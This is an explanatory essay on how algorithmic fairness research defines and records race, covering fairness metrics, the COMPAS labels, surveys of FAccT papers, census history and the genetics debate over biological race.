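# Biological, observable-difference and ethnic-origin conceptions of race in machine learning fairness research

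## What race can mean in a test of algorithmic fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning research that studies whether automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others. Machine learning software finds patterns in past records and uses them to predict, for example, who will repay a loan or commit another crime. Researchers look for bias by comparing these predictions across groups, and race is one of the groupings that concern them most. Comparing predictions by race requires a racial label for every person in the data.

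The meaning of a race label is less settled than the calculations researchers do with it. Race may mean an inherited bodily difference, something strangers perceive, descent from a people or place, a rank in society, or a category that anti-discrimination law protects. Fairness researchers use the legal meaning most often. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) found it in 27 of 60 papers from the field's main conference, while six described race by observable differences and two by origin.

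### How the test works

To test a model for fairness, a researcher needs to know what the model predicted for each person, what actually happened, and which group the person belongs to. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, write these as Ŷ, Y and A. In a lending example where each is either 0 or 1, Ŷ = 1 means the model selected the person for a loan, Y = 1 means the person repaid, and A marks which of two groups the person is in.

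One common standard is demographic parity. The model must pick out the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The left-hand side is simply the proportion of group 0 that the model picks out. Equality of opportunity is a narrower demand. It concerns only the people for whom the outcome came true, and the model must pick out the same share of those people in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

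Suppose a bank's model rules on 100 applicants from each group.

- Group 0: 50 applicants would repay. The model approves 40 of them, and 10 of the rest.
- Group 1: 25 applicants would repay. The model approves 20 of them, and 5 of the rest.

The model approves 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, so it fails demographic parity. It approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group, so it passes equality of opportunity. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that equality of odds requires equal rates of both kinds of error. The model fails this test because it wrongly approves 20% of the applicants who would not repay in group 0 and about 7% in group 1.

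Researchers have argued at length about which of these standards to prefer, but they have said much less about A, which every standard contains. Computer scientists often call A a "sensitive attribute", a term that Abdu and colleagues trace to privacy research, where it meant information that a person would not want disclosed. Outside privacy research, it is a general name for any group variable. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) observe that such terms usually just refer to a column in the dataset, with little explanation of what the column captures.

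### Where the COMPAS labels came from

The field's best-known dispute shows how little a researcher may know about that column. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, the program had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

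By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS put 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants in the higher-risk band, so it fails demographic parity. It also fails equality of opportunity, because it put 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders in that band. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, reanalysed the data and defended its product, and the dispute led to a large literature.

COMPAS did not take race as an input. ProPublica added racial labels only to test it, using records from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which classified defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American, with 343 cases under "Other". In 2019, Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, how the Sheriff's Office had assigned these labels, and he did not know. Some police forces ask the person, some copy state records, and some rely on what an officer sees. The sociologist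 Pamela Oliver, who studied incarceration in Wisconsin, noted that a person's recorded race can vary between records within a single jurisdiction. In their data sheet for COMPAS in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) say only that county and state employees "plausibly" recorded the original data.

Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, designed a questionnaire for documenting racial categories and tried to fill it in for the COMPAS data, but many of the answers were "unclear". Each defendant has exactly one label, and Hispanic is one of the options, so a defendant who is both Black and Hispanic must appear as one or the other. There is no category for Pacific Islanders or people of Middle Eastern descent, so researchers cannot use the data to test whether COMPAS treats either group badly.

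Analysts then discard some of the detail that the county did record. ProPublica's tables of errors by race cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants out of 7,214, omitting the other 1,064. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses 60,789 COMPAS records in which race is coded only as Black or not, so white, Hispanic and Asian defendants all have the value 0.

This probably does little to undermine ProPublica's finding. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports a US health survey in which observers' labels agreed with people's own for 96% of self-identified Black participants and 98% of white ones. If the labels recorded by booking staff in Florida matched people's own about as often, mislabelling would barely change a gap of 21 percentage points. But agreement in the same survey fell to 35% for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.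 How the recorder determines race matters most for people outside the Black–white comparison and for people the county could reasonably have put in more than one category.

### Five conceptions of race

Even if the Sheriff's Office had kept perfect notes on its procedure, a researcher would still have to say what the procedure was meant to capture. That requires a conception of race, which is an account of what makes people members of different racial groups.

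The biological conception distinguishes racial groups by inherited bodily or genetic traits. *Blood Politics, Ethnic Identity, and Racial Misclassification* recounts that nineteenth-century writers also tied those traits to intelligence, health and personality. Social scientists now widely reject the idea that race is a natural property of a person.

The observable-difference conception defines race as whatever others can perceive. Abdu and colleagues collected phrases such as "darker-skinned", "Afrocentric features" and "black-associated names" under this heading. They count both observable differences and ethnic origin as "biological notions" of race. That label is a little too broad, because parents choose names and children learn accents. Employers can discriminate on either, and researchers can measure that discrimination, without any belief about genes.

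The ethnic-origin conception defines race by descent from a people or place. It appears in fairness papers in phrases like "people of African descent". It overlaps with ethnicity, which is broader and also includes language, religion and custom. Official US definitions rely on origin, though not very consistently. Benthall and Haynes quote the census definition of Black people as those with ancestry from "any of the black racial groups of Africa". This definition depends on the reader already knowing what makes a group black.

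In the social-status conception, race is a ranked position that a society assigns to people. Benthall and Haynes hold this view. They describe American racial categories as unequal by construction, with white at the top, and say that people are sorted into them by bodily features. A review of health research, *Socially-assigned race and health*, similarly describes the race others assign to a person as reflecting a group's place in a social hierarchy. Fairness papers that use terms such as "privileged" or "historically marginalized" groups draw on the same idea.

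The legal conception identifies race as a protected class, meaning a group characteristic on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination. Other protected classes in the US include colour, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability. This conception gives researchers a reason to test for racial disparities but almost no help in deciding who belongs to which race, so researchers who start from the law still need another way to classify people.

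Most of the papers that Abdu and colleagues sampled described race in more than one way, and sometimes the meaning changed within a single analysis.

### From a conception to a recorded variable

Operationalisation means turning an abstract concept into something a person can record and count. Even a researcher with a firm conception of race can operationalise it in several ways. The standard list comes from the sociologist Wendy Roth, who argues in *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016) that people use the word "race" for several distinct variables, which correlate but can conflict within a single person. Hanna and colleagues adapted Roth's list for fairness researchers and matched each dimension with the outcomes it may suit.

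| Dimension | What it records | Usual measurement | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How people describe themselves in their own words | Open-ended question | Voting, attitudes, social networks |
| Self-classification | The box a person ticks on a form | Question with fixed options | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, by appearance | What others take a person to be on sight | Interviewer classifies at first glance | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
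| Observed race, by interaction | What others conclude from accent, language or surname | Interviewer classifies after talking to the person | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
| Reflected race | What people believe others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify |
| Phenotype | Bodily appearance | Rating or measurement of skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice, health care |

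The last column is based on causal reasoning. A shopkeeper who follows a customer around the store is reacting to the customer's appearance, not to the race the customer reported on a census form. A researcher who uses census responses to study shopkeepers will group some customers differently than the shopkeepers would, and may therefore understate the amount of discrimination. For criminal justice, Hanna and colleagues recommend observed race or phenotype. A sheriff's label would then be a good choice for testing COMPAS if an officer assigned it by sight, but a worse one if the defendant reported it on a form.

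The pairings are a sensible starting point, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026) used a long-running US survey with four measures of race for the same people. They coded these measures in 29 ways and checked how well each version accounted for wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline. The best version changed with the outcome, as Roth would expect, but also between men and women and with the statistic used to judge fit, so knowing the outcome does not by itself settle which measure to use.

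The survey's default race variable never came first, perhaps because of how it was built. Survey staff combined the interviewer's observation, the father's race, the language spoken at home and a list of Spanish surnames, which mixed several of Roth's dimensions in one column. Interviewers also had instructions to code Filipino descent as Hispanic, at a time when the US census classed Filipino Americans as Asian.

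Self-reports are also imperfect, because people's answers can change. According to *Diversity-in-a-dish*, an analysis of US census data found that 9.8 million people, about 6% of respondents, gave a different race or ethnicity in 2010 than in 2000. Official records can disagree too, because relatives or officials supply the race on birth and death certificates, while the census relies on self-identification. *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* points out that an American could in theory be recorded as one race at birth, another in a census and a third at death. For this reason, Benthall and Haynes want datasets to record who assigned each racial label, when, and in what circumstances.

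Roth's original list has one more dimension, racial ancestry, which Hanna and colleagues deliberately left out of their table. They explain that geneticists, biomedical researchers and sociologists of science have criticised using "race" to mean genetic ancestry (the populations from which a person's DNA came), and that other scholars have criticised what commercial DNA tests lead customers to believe about their race. They also warn fairness practitioners not to equate race with genomes.

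The worry is reasonable, but the omission also excludes measures of ancestry that rely on asking people rather than testing their DNA. *Multiple measures for self-identification improve matching donors with patients* describes a survey for matching stem cell donors with patients. Respondents ticked the regions their ancestors came from, weighted those answers on a 100-point scale, and answered separately for relatives such as grandparents. These questions require neither a genetic test nor a belief in biological race. A fairness researcher who picks a measure from the table will find none that fits the ethnic-origin conception.

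### One person under every conception

Roth illustrates the dimensions of race with Salvador, a restaurant worker in New York. Salvador gives his race as Puerto Rican and ticks "White" on the census. Some Americans see him as Black, and he expects them to take him for Hispanic because of his accent and name. Smith, Martinez and colleagues quote this passage in *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*.

A person's race can likewise depend on which conception is used. Marisol, a hypothetical example, grew up in Santo Domingo and moved to Florida at twenty. She has dark brown skin and a Spanish accent, and a DNA test puts her ancestry at 50% European, 42% African and 8% Indigenous American.

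Someone with a biological conception of race still needs a rule for turning those percentages into a race. Marisol is Black under the old American "one-drop rule", which counts anyone with any African ancestry as Black, but white under a rule that goes by the largest share of ancestry.

Under the observable-difference conception, a person's race depends on who is observing and how. A passer-by might see a woman as Black, while a landlord who hears her on the telephone might take her to be Hispanic. Software classifications can vary too. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) describes a program called FairFace that assigns race from photographs under two schemes. One has four categories (White, Black, Asian, Indian) and the other has seven, including Latino. The same woman's photograph could be classified as Black under the first and Latino under the second.

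By ethnic origin Marisol is Dominican, or Hispanic on the US census definition, and also of African descent. In terms of social status, she did not count as Black at home because, as Mickel notes, "Black" is a word for Haitians in the Dominican Republic. In Florida strangers may well rank her with Black Americans, though only the country she lives in has changed. Under US anti-discrimination law she could complain of unfair treatment based on race, colour or national origin, depending on what provoked it.

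If Marisol were arrested in Broward County, the clerk would have to record her race as a single category, and Black, Hispanic or Other would each be defensible. A dataset that records only Black or not Black would then code her as 1 if the clerk chose Black and 0 otherwise.

A few such choices can change the result of a test. In the bank example, suppose group 1 is the Black applicants and group 0 is everyone else. The model turned down five people in group 1 who would have repaid. If three of them are people like Marisol, and a different clerk records them as Hispanic, they move to group 0. The model now approves 40 of the 53 good applicants in group 0 (75%) and 20 of the 22 in group 1 (91%). It previously satisfied equality of opportunity exactly, but now it appears to favour Black applicants, even though its decisions about all 200 people are the same.

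## How often fairness papers use each meaning, and why

Abdu and colleagues took their 60 papers from the first three years of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which first met in 2018. They chose those years to see how a young field picks its racial categories before the choices become habit. Later surveys cover more papers, including more recent ones, but apparently none has sorted papers by their conception of race, so this small count is still the best evidence of how often each conception is used.

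### How one author coded the papers

Abdu did the selection and coding alone, starting with every FAccT paper from 2018 to 2020. Abdu kept those whose abstracts contained "fair", "bias", "discriminat", "disparate" or "parit", fragments that also match words such as "unfair" and "disparities". Abdu then narrowed these to papers that contained "race", "racism" or "racial", and removed by hand any that used the words in another sense. Of the 65 papers left, Abdu dropped five extended abstracts because they were too short for authors to explain their racial categories.

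A paper that tested face recognition by skin tone but never used the word "race" would have been excluded. There were probably few of these, since papers on skin tone usually mention race somewhere.

Abdu then went through each paper line by line and marked the passages that described what separates one racial group from another. Some codes, such as legal protection, came from earlier criticism of the field. When no existing code fit a passage, Abdu made a new one from the paper's own words. On a second pass, Abdu applied the full list to every paper and then merged codes with similar meanings. Abdu also noted each paper's racial categories, its treatment of multiracial people and any reason the authors gave for their choices.

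The published method mentions no second coder, so it is unknown how often another reader would have agreed. Some disagreement probably wouldn't change the large counts much, but it could matter for the small ones. Noticing a single overlooked sentence, for example, could have raised the number of papers on ethnic origin from two to three.

### What the authors took race to be

| What separates racial groups | Papers | Share of 60 | Phrases from the papers |
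|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | 27 | 45% | "members of protected classes" |
| Status | 25 | 42% | "historically marginalized groups", "privileged group" |
| Minority status | 17 | 28% | "majority group", "minority races" |
| Sensitivity | 17 | 28% | "sensitive attribute" |
| Social salience | 10 | 17% | "socially salient group" |
| Recorded label | 7 | 12% | "racial labels" |
| Observable differences | 6 | 10% | "darker-skinned", "black-associated names" |
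| Personal identity | 4 | 7% | "self-reported race/ethnicity" |
| Origin | 2 | 3% | "people of African descent", "European demographics" |

Abdu counted a paper under every description of race that appeared anywhere in it, so the counts for the 60 papers add up to 115, or about two per paper. Even so, Abdu found no description of race by appearance, names or speech in 54 of the papers, and none by origin in 58.

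In this coding, a group has minority status if it is small in number. A small group can get worse predictions simply because the model had few examples to learn from. A group is socially salient if it matters in the setting under study. Chouldechova and colleagues, for instance, found their most significant difference between people whose race was "Unknown" and everyone else, but discounted it because "Unknown" is not a racial group that anyone belongs to outside the dataset.

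The order at the top of the table is not very secure. Legal protection leads status by two papers, and a second coder could easily have erased that margin. Some authors who used status language may also not have thought of race as a social rank. For example, Abdu and colleagues quote a passage in which Friedler and colleagues define S as the sensitive attribute and S = 1 as the privileged class. "Privileged" may just be the customary name there for the group coded 1. Benthall and Haynes complained in 2019 that analysts treat ranked positions as neutral labels, and an author can do that even while calling one of the labels privileged.

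### Racial categories, multiracial people and reasons

Only 24 of the 60 papers name the racial groups they compare. Another 12 include race in a formal method but let whoever applies the method choose the groups. The other 24 mention race as an example, or discuss it without dividing people into groups.

The papers that name groups use 14 different schemes. Eleven papers compare Black and white people, three compare white and non-white people, and two compare Black and non-Black people. Two computer vision papers sort people by skin tone. Eight papers use more than two races, with nine schemes among them. All nine include Black and white, seven include Hispanic, and five include Asian. No paper uses the exact categories of the US census.

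Four papers change their racial categories from one analysis to the next. One starts with seven categories: Asian, Black, Hispanic, Mixed, White, Other and Unknown. Its second analysis has no Asian or Hispanic category, and its third compares only Black and white people. A reader cannot tell whether the Asian and Hispanic people were moved into "Other" for the second analysis or dropped from the data. Only one of the four papers gives a reason for the change, which is that some groups were too small for reliable statistics.

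Only three of the 24 papers report how they handled multiracial people. One put them all under "mixed", one put them under "other", and one left them out. A researcher comparing Black and white people could also count someone with one Black and one white parent in both groups, or only in the Black group.

Abdu and colleagues worry that because all of these choices are defensible, a researcher who does not have to report the choice can pick whichever one suits the result. Governments have exploited the same freedom. In a summary of the study from December 2023, Abdu cites an effort by Louisiana to weaken Black voters by reclassifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black.

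Thirteen papers give some reason for their categories, and nine of these are among the 24 that name groups. Some papers give more than one reason. Five cite relevance to the setting under study, four cite earlier research, four cite the available data, four cite technical limits, and three cite reliability or precision.

Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested facial analysis software in 2018, gave several reasons for using skin colour instead of race. They considered racial labels "unstable", and they noted that cameras' default settings suit lighter skin. They chose the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types, because dermatologists use it. Using skin colour in place of race was becoming a convention by 2020, when Yang and colleagues did the same and cited "prior work", meaning Buolamwini and Gebru.

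Abdu and colleagues ask researchers to explain why their racial categories fit the problem at hand. They do not want everyone to use the same scheme, since the groups that matter in one setting may not matter in another. Their request seems to have had little effect so far. Mickel observed in 2024 that researchers still paid little attention to justifying their categories.

### No code for biology

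Abdu and colleagues write that "biological notions of race appear infrequently", citing the low counts for observable differences and origin. These counts cannot support the claim, because none of the nine codes represents the biological conception.

The phrases behind the two codes show the problem. A geneticist or a historian of the slave trade might write "people of African descent". One phrase in the observable-difference row describes how race was recorded rather than what it means, since it concerns coders who relied on photographs or language when a person had not stated a race.

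Authors who rely on appearance may reject the idea that race is biological. Borradaile and colleagues, whose coders classified Twitter users by race, described race as fluid and socially constructed. Buolamwini and Gebru measured skin type because they distrusted racial labels. Conversely, an author who believed that races differ genetically could write "protected class" throughout a paper, and Abdu would have had no reason to code it as anything but legal.

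Counting the word "biology" would not solve this, because a paper can describe the biological conception of race without accepting it. *Tell, Don't Show* (2025), a study of themes in literature, is unusual in language technology because it defines race at all. Its annotators marked passages that mention or discuss race, and their instructions presented race as overlapping with ethnicity, religion, geography, biology and culture. But the paper also calls race socially constructed, and one of the definitions it borrows describes race as a classification system based on a *belief* in inherited, fixed characteristics.

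The FAccT count therefore doesn't show how many authors thought race was biological. To find out, a coder would have to look for claims that people belong to a race because of inherited traits. Most of the papers probably make no claim either way, since 47 of the 60 give no reason for their categories.

The table also doesn't reliably show which kind of race the papers' data recorded. If a researcher tests COMPAS and calls race a protected class, Abdu would count the paper under legal protection, even if a booking officer in Broward County had assigned every label by looking at the defendant. Perceived race may therefore be quite common in the data of papers that never describe race that way.

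### Surveys since 2020

Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, searched the main archive of language technology research for papers that mention race. They discarded the many that did so only in passing and studied the remaining 79. Among those that sorted people or texts by race, they found 47 classification schemes.

| How the authors determined race | Schemes |
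|---|---|
| First names or surnames | 11 |
| Explicit keywords such as "Black woman" | 10 |
| Alignment with US census groups | 9 |
| Self-report | 6 |
| Prediction by software | 5 |
| External or public sources | 4 |
| Crowdworkers | 2 |

Other people perceive names, so nearly a quarter of these schemes rest on an observable difference. Some of the names come from a 1998 study in which introductory psychology students judged which ones were more likely to belong to white or to Black Americans. The share based on observable difference is more than twice the 10% in the FAccT sample, but Field and colleagues counted ways of assigning people or texts to a race, while Abdu counted ways of describing what race is. A researcher can use a list of names for convenience and still think of race as a legal category.

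The two surveys found largely similar choices of groups. Of the 47 schemes in language technology, 20 had only Black and white, and 13 had four or more groups. Very few papers considered Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. But language researchers who gave a source for their categories most often named the US census, whereas no FAccT paper had used the exact census scheme.

Two larger surveys include more recent work. One, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025), reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from the preceding ten years, taken from FAccT, two general AI conferences and the language technology archive. Race or ethnicity was a subject in 57 of them, and gender in 151. Those 57 papers often treated race and ethnicity as the same thing, which would make it hard to separate out an ethnic-origin conception. Most of the 189 papers (155) also had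 no working definition of "bias".

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among papers on AI ethics or safety, 450 abstracts mentioned race. Race was a substantial topic in 254 of them and only an attribute of the data in the other 196. Of the 254, 137 referred to "racial or ethnic minorities" without saying which. This resembles the minority-status row of the FAccT table, but abstracts are short, and the full papers may well name and define the groups.

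None of these surveys repeats Abdu's coding, so they cannot show whether observable differences or ethnic origin have become more common as descriptions of race. No comparable count seems to exist for computer vision, medical AI, or FAccT itself since 2021. The proportions may well have changed. Abdu and colleagues note that the conference has become more self-critical since 2020 and cites more work from the humanities. Silva and Oduro found 79 papers with a substantial focus on race at FAccT alone, so a new count would have many papers to draw on.

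### Why appearance and origin are rare

Nobody has asked the researchers why they described race as they did, although Abdu and colleagues suggest interviews as a next step. So any explanation has to rest on the reasons given in 13 papers and on patterns in the counts.

The best-supported explanation is that computer scientists like methods that work on any data. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that fairness research inherited this preference from machine learning. A typical technical paper defines A as a protected attribute, such as race or gender, and sets A = 1 for the privileged group. The algebra that follows is the same whatever A means, so specifying that A is skin tone would make the result sound narrower without making it more correct.

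Wang sees some good in this, because a method built to detect racial discrimination can then draw attention to a neglected subject such as disability. But researchers can take it too far. One well-known test of language models started from 16 stereotypes, including the idea that women do not belong in science and engineering. Its designers enlarged the test by applying every stereotype to every group, which produced sentences saying that Asians do not belong in those fields, nearly the opposite of the usual stereotype.

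The FAccT counts fit Wang's account. Of the 60 papers, 36 never settled on a set of racial groups, so they had little reason to discuss skin or ancestry. Half of the papers appealed to performance values such as accuracy or efficiency, and 45% appealed to justice. The phrase "sensitive attribute" appeared often in papers that stressed performance and rarely in papers that stressed justice. It is only an inference that a preference for generality caused the shortage of papers on appearance and origin, and it does not apply to the 24 papers that did name racial groups.

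For those papers, inherited data is a more likely cause. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences*, a white paper from a nonprofit organisation, notes that data on race is often unavailable. Researchers therefore use the data they can get. Rodolfa and colleagues combined race and ethnicity in one field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had done so. Dwork and colleagues had no sensitive attribute in their data and used the first two-valued column as a stand-in. The practice continues in *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of how language models represent race, which explains that its categories follow the structure of the datasets and that using them is not an endorsement.

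Only four FAccT papers cited the available data as a reason for their categories. Data probably influenced the choice in more papers, since 15 of the 24 with named groups gave no reason. The methods used with richer data also suggest this influence. Both papers that measured skin tone used images, and language researchers, who work with text, often used names. Someone with a spreadsheet of loan applicants may have only a column headed "race", and would naturally describe it in general terms. Descent is harder to identify from a photograph or a sentence than skin colour or a name, which may be why origin is the rarest description.

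US discrimination law certainly supplied vocabulary such as "protected class", which an author can use without defining race. The law may also lead authors away from the rarer conceptions more directly. Yang and colleagues' list of the attributes that US law protects has separate entries for race, colour and national origin. An author who thinks in these terms might treat skin tone as a matter of colour and descent as a matter of national origin, and connect neither with race. This is a guess, as no author is on record as having reasoned that way.

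The law cannot fully explain this pattern, because fewer than half of the papers use legal language. The law also distinguishes between protected attributes. Wang points out that US courts apply "strict scrutiny", their most demanding test, to an algorithm's use of race, but only "intermediate scrutiny" to its use of gender. Researchers who write "race or gender" as if the two were interchangeable are following the customs of computer science rather than the law.

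The field's focus on the United States may matter too. Field and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed concerned the US, and Abdu and colleagues trace the usual categories to American slavery and segregation. "Black" and "white" are so familiar to American readers that authors may see no need to define them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and checking it would require a similar count of papers from other countries. It also explains the use of appearance better than the use of origin, because American authors who had copied the official US definitions would have brought the language of ancestry into their papers.

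Technical limits on the number of groups only partly explain which conception of race a paper uses. Some fairness algorithms accept only two groups, so Friedler and colleagues coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0. Kearns and colleagues, who worked with data on communities, limited their test to the percentages of white and Black residents to keep the computation manageable. Such limits help explain the many two-group schemes and probably the neglect of multiracial people. But a two-group algorithm does not prevent researchers from using the observable-difference conception, because they can divide faces into lighter and darker as easily as people into white and Black. Ethnic origin is harder to fit into two groups, because a person may have ancestors from several places.

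Scholars' rejection of biological race may not explain why fairness researchers avoided biological language, because researchers in these years may not have been following that scholarship. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, describes the field as mostly disconnected from scholarship on racism, and Hanna and colleagues observed that researchers adopted racial categories with little attention to their history. Some researchers may still have absorbed a general unease about biological race, or expected reviewers to object to it, but we can't tell from the papers.

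Even if that scholarship had strongly influenced fairness research, it would not explain why only six papers described race by observable differences. Hanna and colleagues regard race as a social construct but still recommend using observed race to study discrimination. If more fairness researchers had read the literature on race, there would probably be more papers about skin tone and names.

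## The view that race is a social status, not a biological trait

Few fairness researchers defend a biological conception of race. But Benthall and Haynes argue, as do Hanna and colleagues, that the field's methods still treat race as a natural property of individuals. Both papers favour the social-status conception, mainly on historical grounds.

### How states made racial categories

In 1790 the US Congress limited naturalisation to "free white" immigrants who had lived in the country for two years. The first census, taken the same year, counted free white people, other free persons and slaves. These categories were based on people's rights as much as their physical traits.

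Later censuses divided Black Americans by ancestry, and the divisions kept changing. In 1890 enumerators had separate labels for "mulattoes", "quadroons" (one-quarter Black) and "octoroons" (one-eighth). The 1900 census dropped all three. "Mulatto" came back in 1910 and 1920, and in 1930 the census adopted the one-drop rule. A woman with one Black great-grandparent could have been an octoroon in 1890, Black in 1900, a mulatto in 1910 and a Negro in 1930.

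The one-drop rule is good evidence that the categories ranked people. It classified anyone with one Black ancestor as Black, even if all their other ancestors were white. Biological inheritance has no such asymmetry, since a child gets about half of its DNA from each parent. The rule makes sense as a way to guard a privileged status, and Benthall and Haynes say it treated blackness as a contaminant.

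Two Supreme Court cases show the same thing in law. Takao Ozawa, a Japanese immigrant, applied for citizenship and pointed out that many Japanese people have pale skin. In November 1922 the Court replied that skin colour was an impractical test because it varies so much within each race. It held that "white" meant Caucasian and that Ozawa was not Caucasian. Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, then relied on the race science of the day, which classed north Indians as Caucasian. In February 1923 the Court ruled against him too, because ordinary people did not think of Indians as white. The Court had rejected appearance as a test in one case and scientific classification in the other, and it classed both men as not white.

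Scientists helped to draw that line. Hanna and colleagues trace part of modern social statistics to Francis Galton, who wrote of "lower races" and used statistics to argue that Europeans had greater natural ability. Galton's followers in the eugenics movement wanted the state to control who had children. By 1926, 23 of the 48 US states had laws that permitted sterilisation, and 41 colonies and states banned interracial marriage at the peak.

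The categories have continued to change for political reasons, often better ones than before. In 1960 the census began asking people to state their own race, partly because of pressure from the civil rights movement. A 1977 federal directive set out five groups, including Hispanic. Hanna and colleagues suspect that this is why the Broward County Sheriff's Office listed Hispanic as a race in the COMPAS data. A 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity, separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people choose more than one race. In 2024 the government reversed the change to Hispanic by putting race and ethnicity into a single question. It also gave Middle Eastern and North African people, who had previously counted as white, their own category.

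This history is strong evidence that governments set the boundaries. It is weaker evidence that the groups have no biological basis, because people can draw categories for bad reasons and still pick out real differences. Settling that question requires genetic data.

### What genetics shows

The best-known evidence against biological race comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (1972), he sorted the world's populations into seven conventional races and examined 17 genes that vary between people, mostly for blood groups and blood proteins. He calculated how much of the total variation lay within populations, between populations of the same race, and between races.

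| Where the variation lies | Share |
|---|---|
| Between people in the same population | 85.4% |
| Between populations of the same race | 8.3% |
| Between races | 6.3% |

Lewontin concluded that racial classification had virtually no genetic significance. Later studies with far more data have found similar proportions.

In *Human Genetic Diversity: Lewontin's Fallacy* (2003), the statistician A. W. F. Edwards accepted Lewontin's figures but rejected his conclusion. Edwards argued that Lewontin had analyzed genes one at a time and averaged the results, which discarded the information in how genes vary together.

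For example, suppose that 30% of people in one population carry a certain genetic variant, and 70% in another population of the same size. About 84% of the variation then lies within the populations, much as Lewontin found. Anyone who guesses a person's population from this variant alone will be wrong 30% of the time. But someone who uses many such variants, all independent of each other, and picks the population that most of them indicate will be wrong about 8% of the time with 11 variants, under 3% with 21, and about one time in 75,000 with 101.

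Lewontin and Edwards were both right about the numbers. Lewontin showed that knowing someone's race reveals little about which version of a typical gene they carry. This undermines the old belief that races are sharply different kinds of people, but it does not rule out finding traces in a person's DNA of where their ancestors lived, or large differences between races in a few genes, such as some that affect skin colour.

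Edwards showed that many small genetic differences, taken together, can reliably indicate a person's ancestry. That does not make the groups natural units, because the method also works on groups that nobody calls races. For example, in *Genes Mirror Geography within Europe* (2008), Novembre and colleagues used DNA to place half of their European subjects within about 310 kilometres of where their families came from. Accurate classification also doesn't show that groups differ in intelligence, character or any other trait that might matter to a bank or court. Edwards warned against basing moral equality on biological similarity, because anyone who then found a difference would have an argument for inequality.

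Genetic differences between people mostly increase gradually with geographic distance, with small jumps at barriers such as oceans and deserts. Genetic diversity is greatest within Africa, so the category "Black" groups together some of the most genetically varied people in the world. Someone who knew only the genetics would have little reason to draw racial boundaries where Americans do, and no reason to adopt the one-drop rule.

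### Philosophers who defend a thin biological concept

Some philosophers think race is biologically real in a much weaker sense than Galton had in mind. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition of this position, called "racial population naturalism". It holds that some genetically significant groupings might properly be called "races", even though no trait belongs to all and only the members of one race.

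In *Rethinking Race* (2017), Michael Hardimon defines a "minimalist race" as a group of people who differ from other groups in patterns of visible physical features, who share an ancestry peculiar to the group, and whose ancestors came from a distinctive geographic area. This definition does not rank races or link race to ability. He uses a separate term, "socialrace", for groups that a society treats as races and places in a hierarchy.

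Quayshawn Spencer goes further in *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2014), arguing that Americans already use "race" for a set of real biological populations. Spencer relies on a 2002 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which ran clustering software on 377 genetic markers from 1,056 people in 52 populations. When set to find five clusters, the software produced groups that roughly matched Africa, Eurasia west of the Himalayas, East Asia, Oceania and the Americas. The official US categories of 1997 also include five races, which Spencer takes to be the same five groups. Spencer does not claim that these groups differ in any socially important trait.

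The match is imperfect. Rosenberg's software placed most Pakistanis with Europeans, while the official US definition lists Pakistan under "Asian". The number five is also partly the researchers' choice. When they set the software to find six clusters, the sixth was made up mostly of the Kalash, a small people in northern Pakistan whom no census treats as a race.

The main constructionist answer is that these concepts, even if coherent, don't explain what people want race to explain. The leading constructionist Sally Haslanger defines races by hierarchy as well as by ancestry and appearance. A landlord who rejects a Black tenant is responding to what blackness means in that society, and Hardimon's definition deliberately excludes that meaning. Since Hardimon agrees that socialraces exist and matter, much of the disagreement is over which concept should be called "race".

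Constructionists also disagree about whether races could exist without racial hierarchy. Haslanger's definition implies that they could not. Chike Jeffers thinks they could survive as cultural groups, which suggests that hierarchy gave rise to races but does not fully define them. Benthall and Haynes side with Haslanger when they call racial categories unequal by definition.

The social concept of race is more useful for a fairness test. If Spencer is right, a geneticist could estimate how much of a defendant's ancestry belongs to each of the five populations. But ProPublica would learn nothing from that estimate about how police, judges and employers had treated the defendant, and this treatment shaped the records that COMPAS used.

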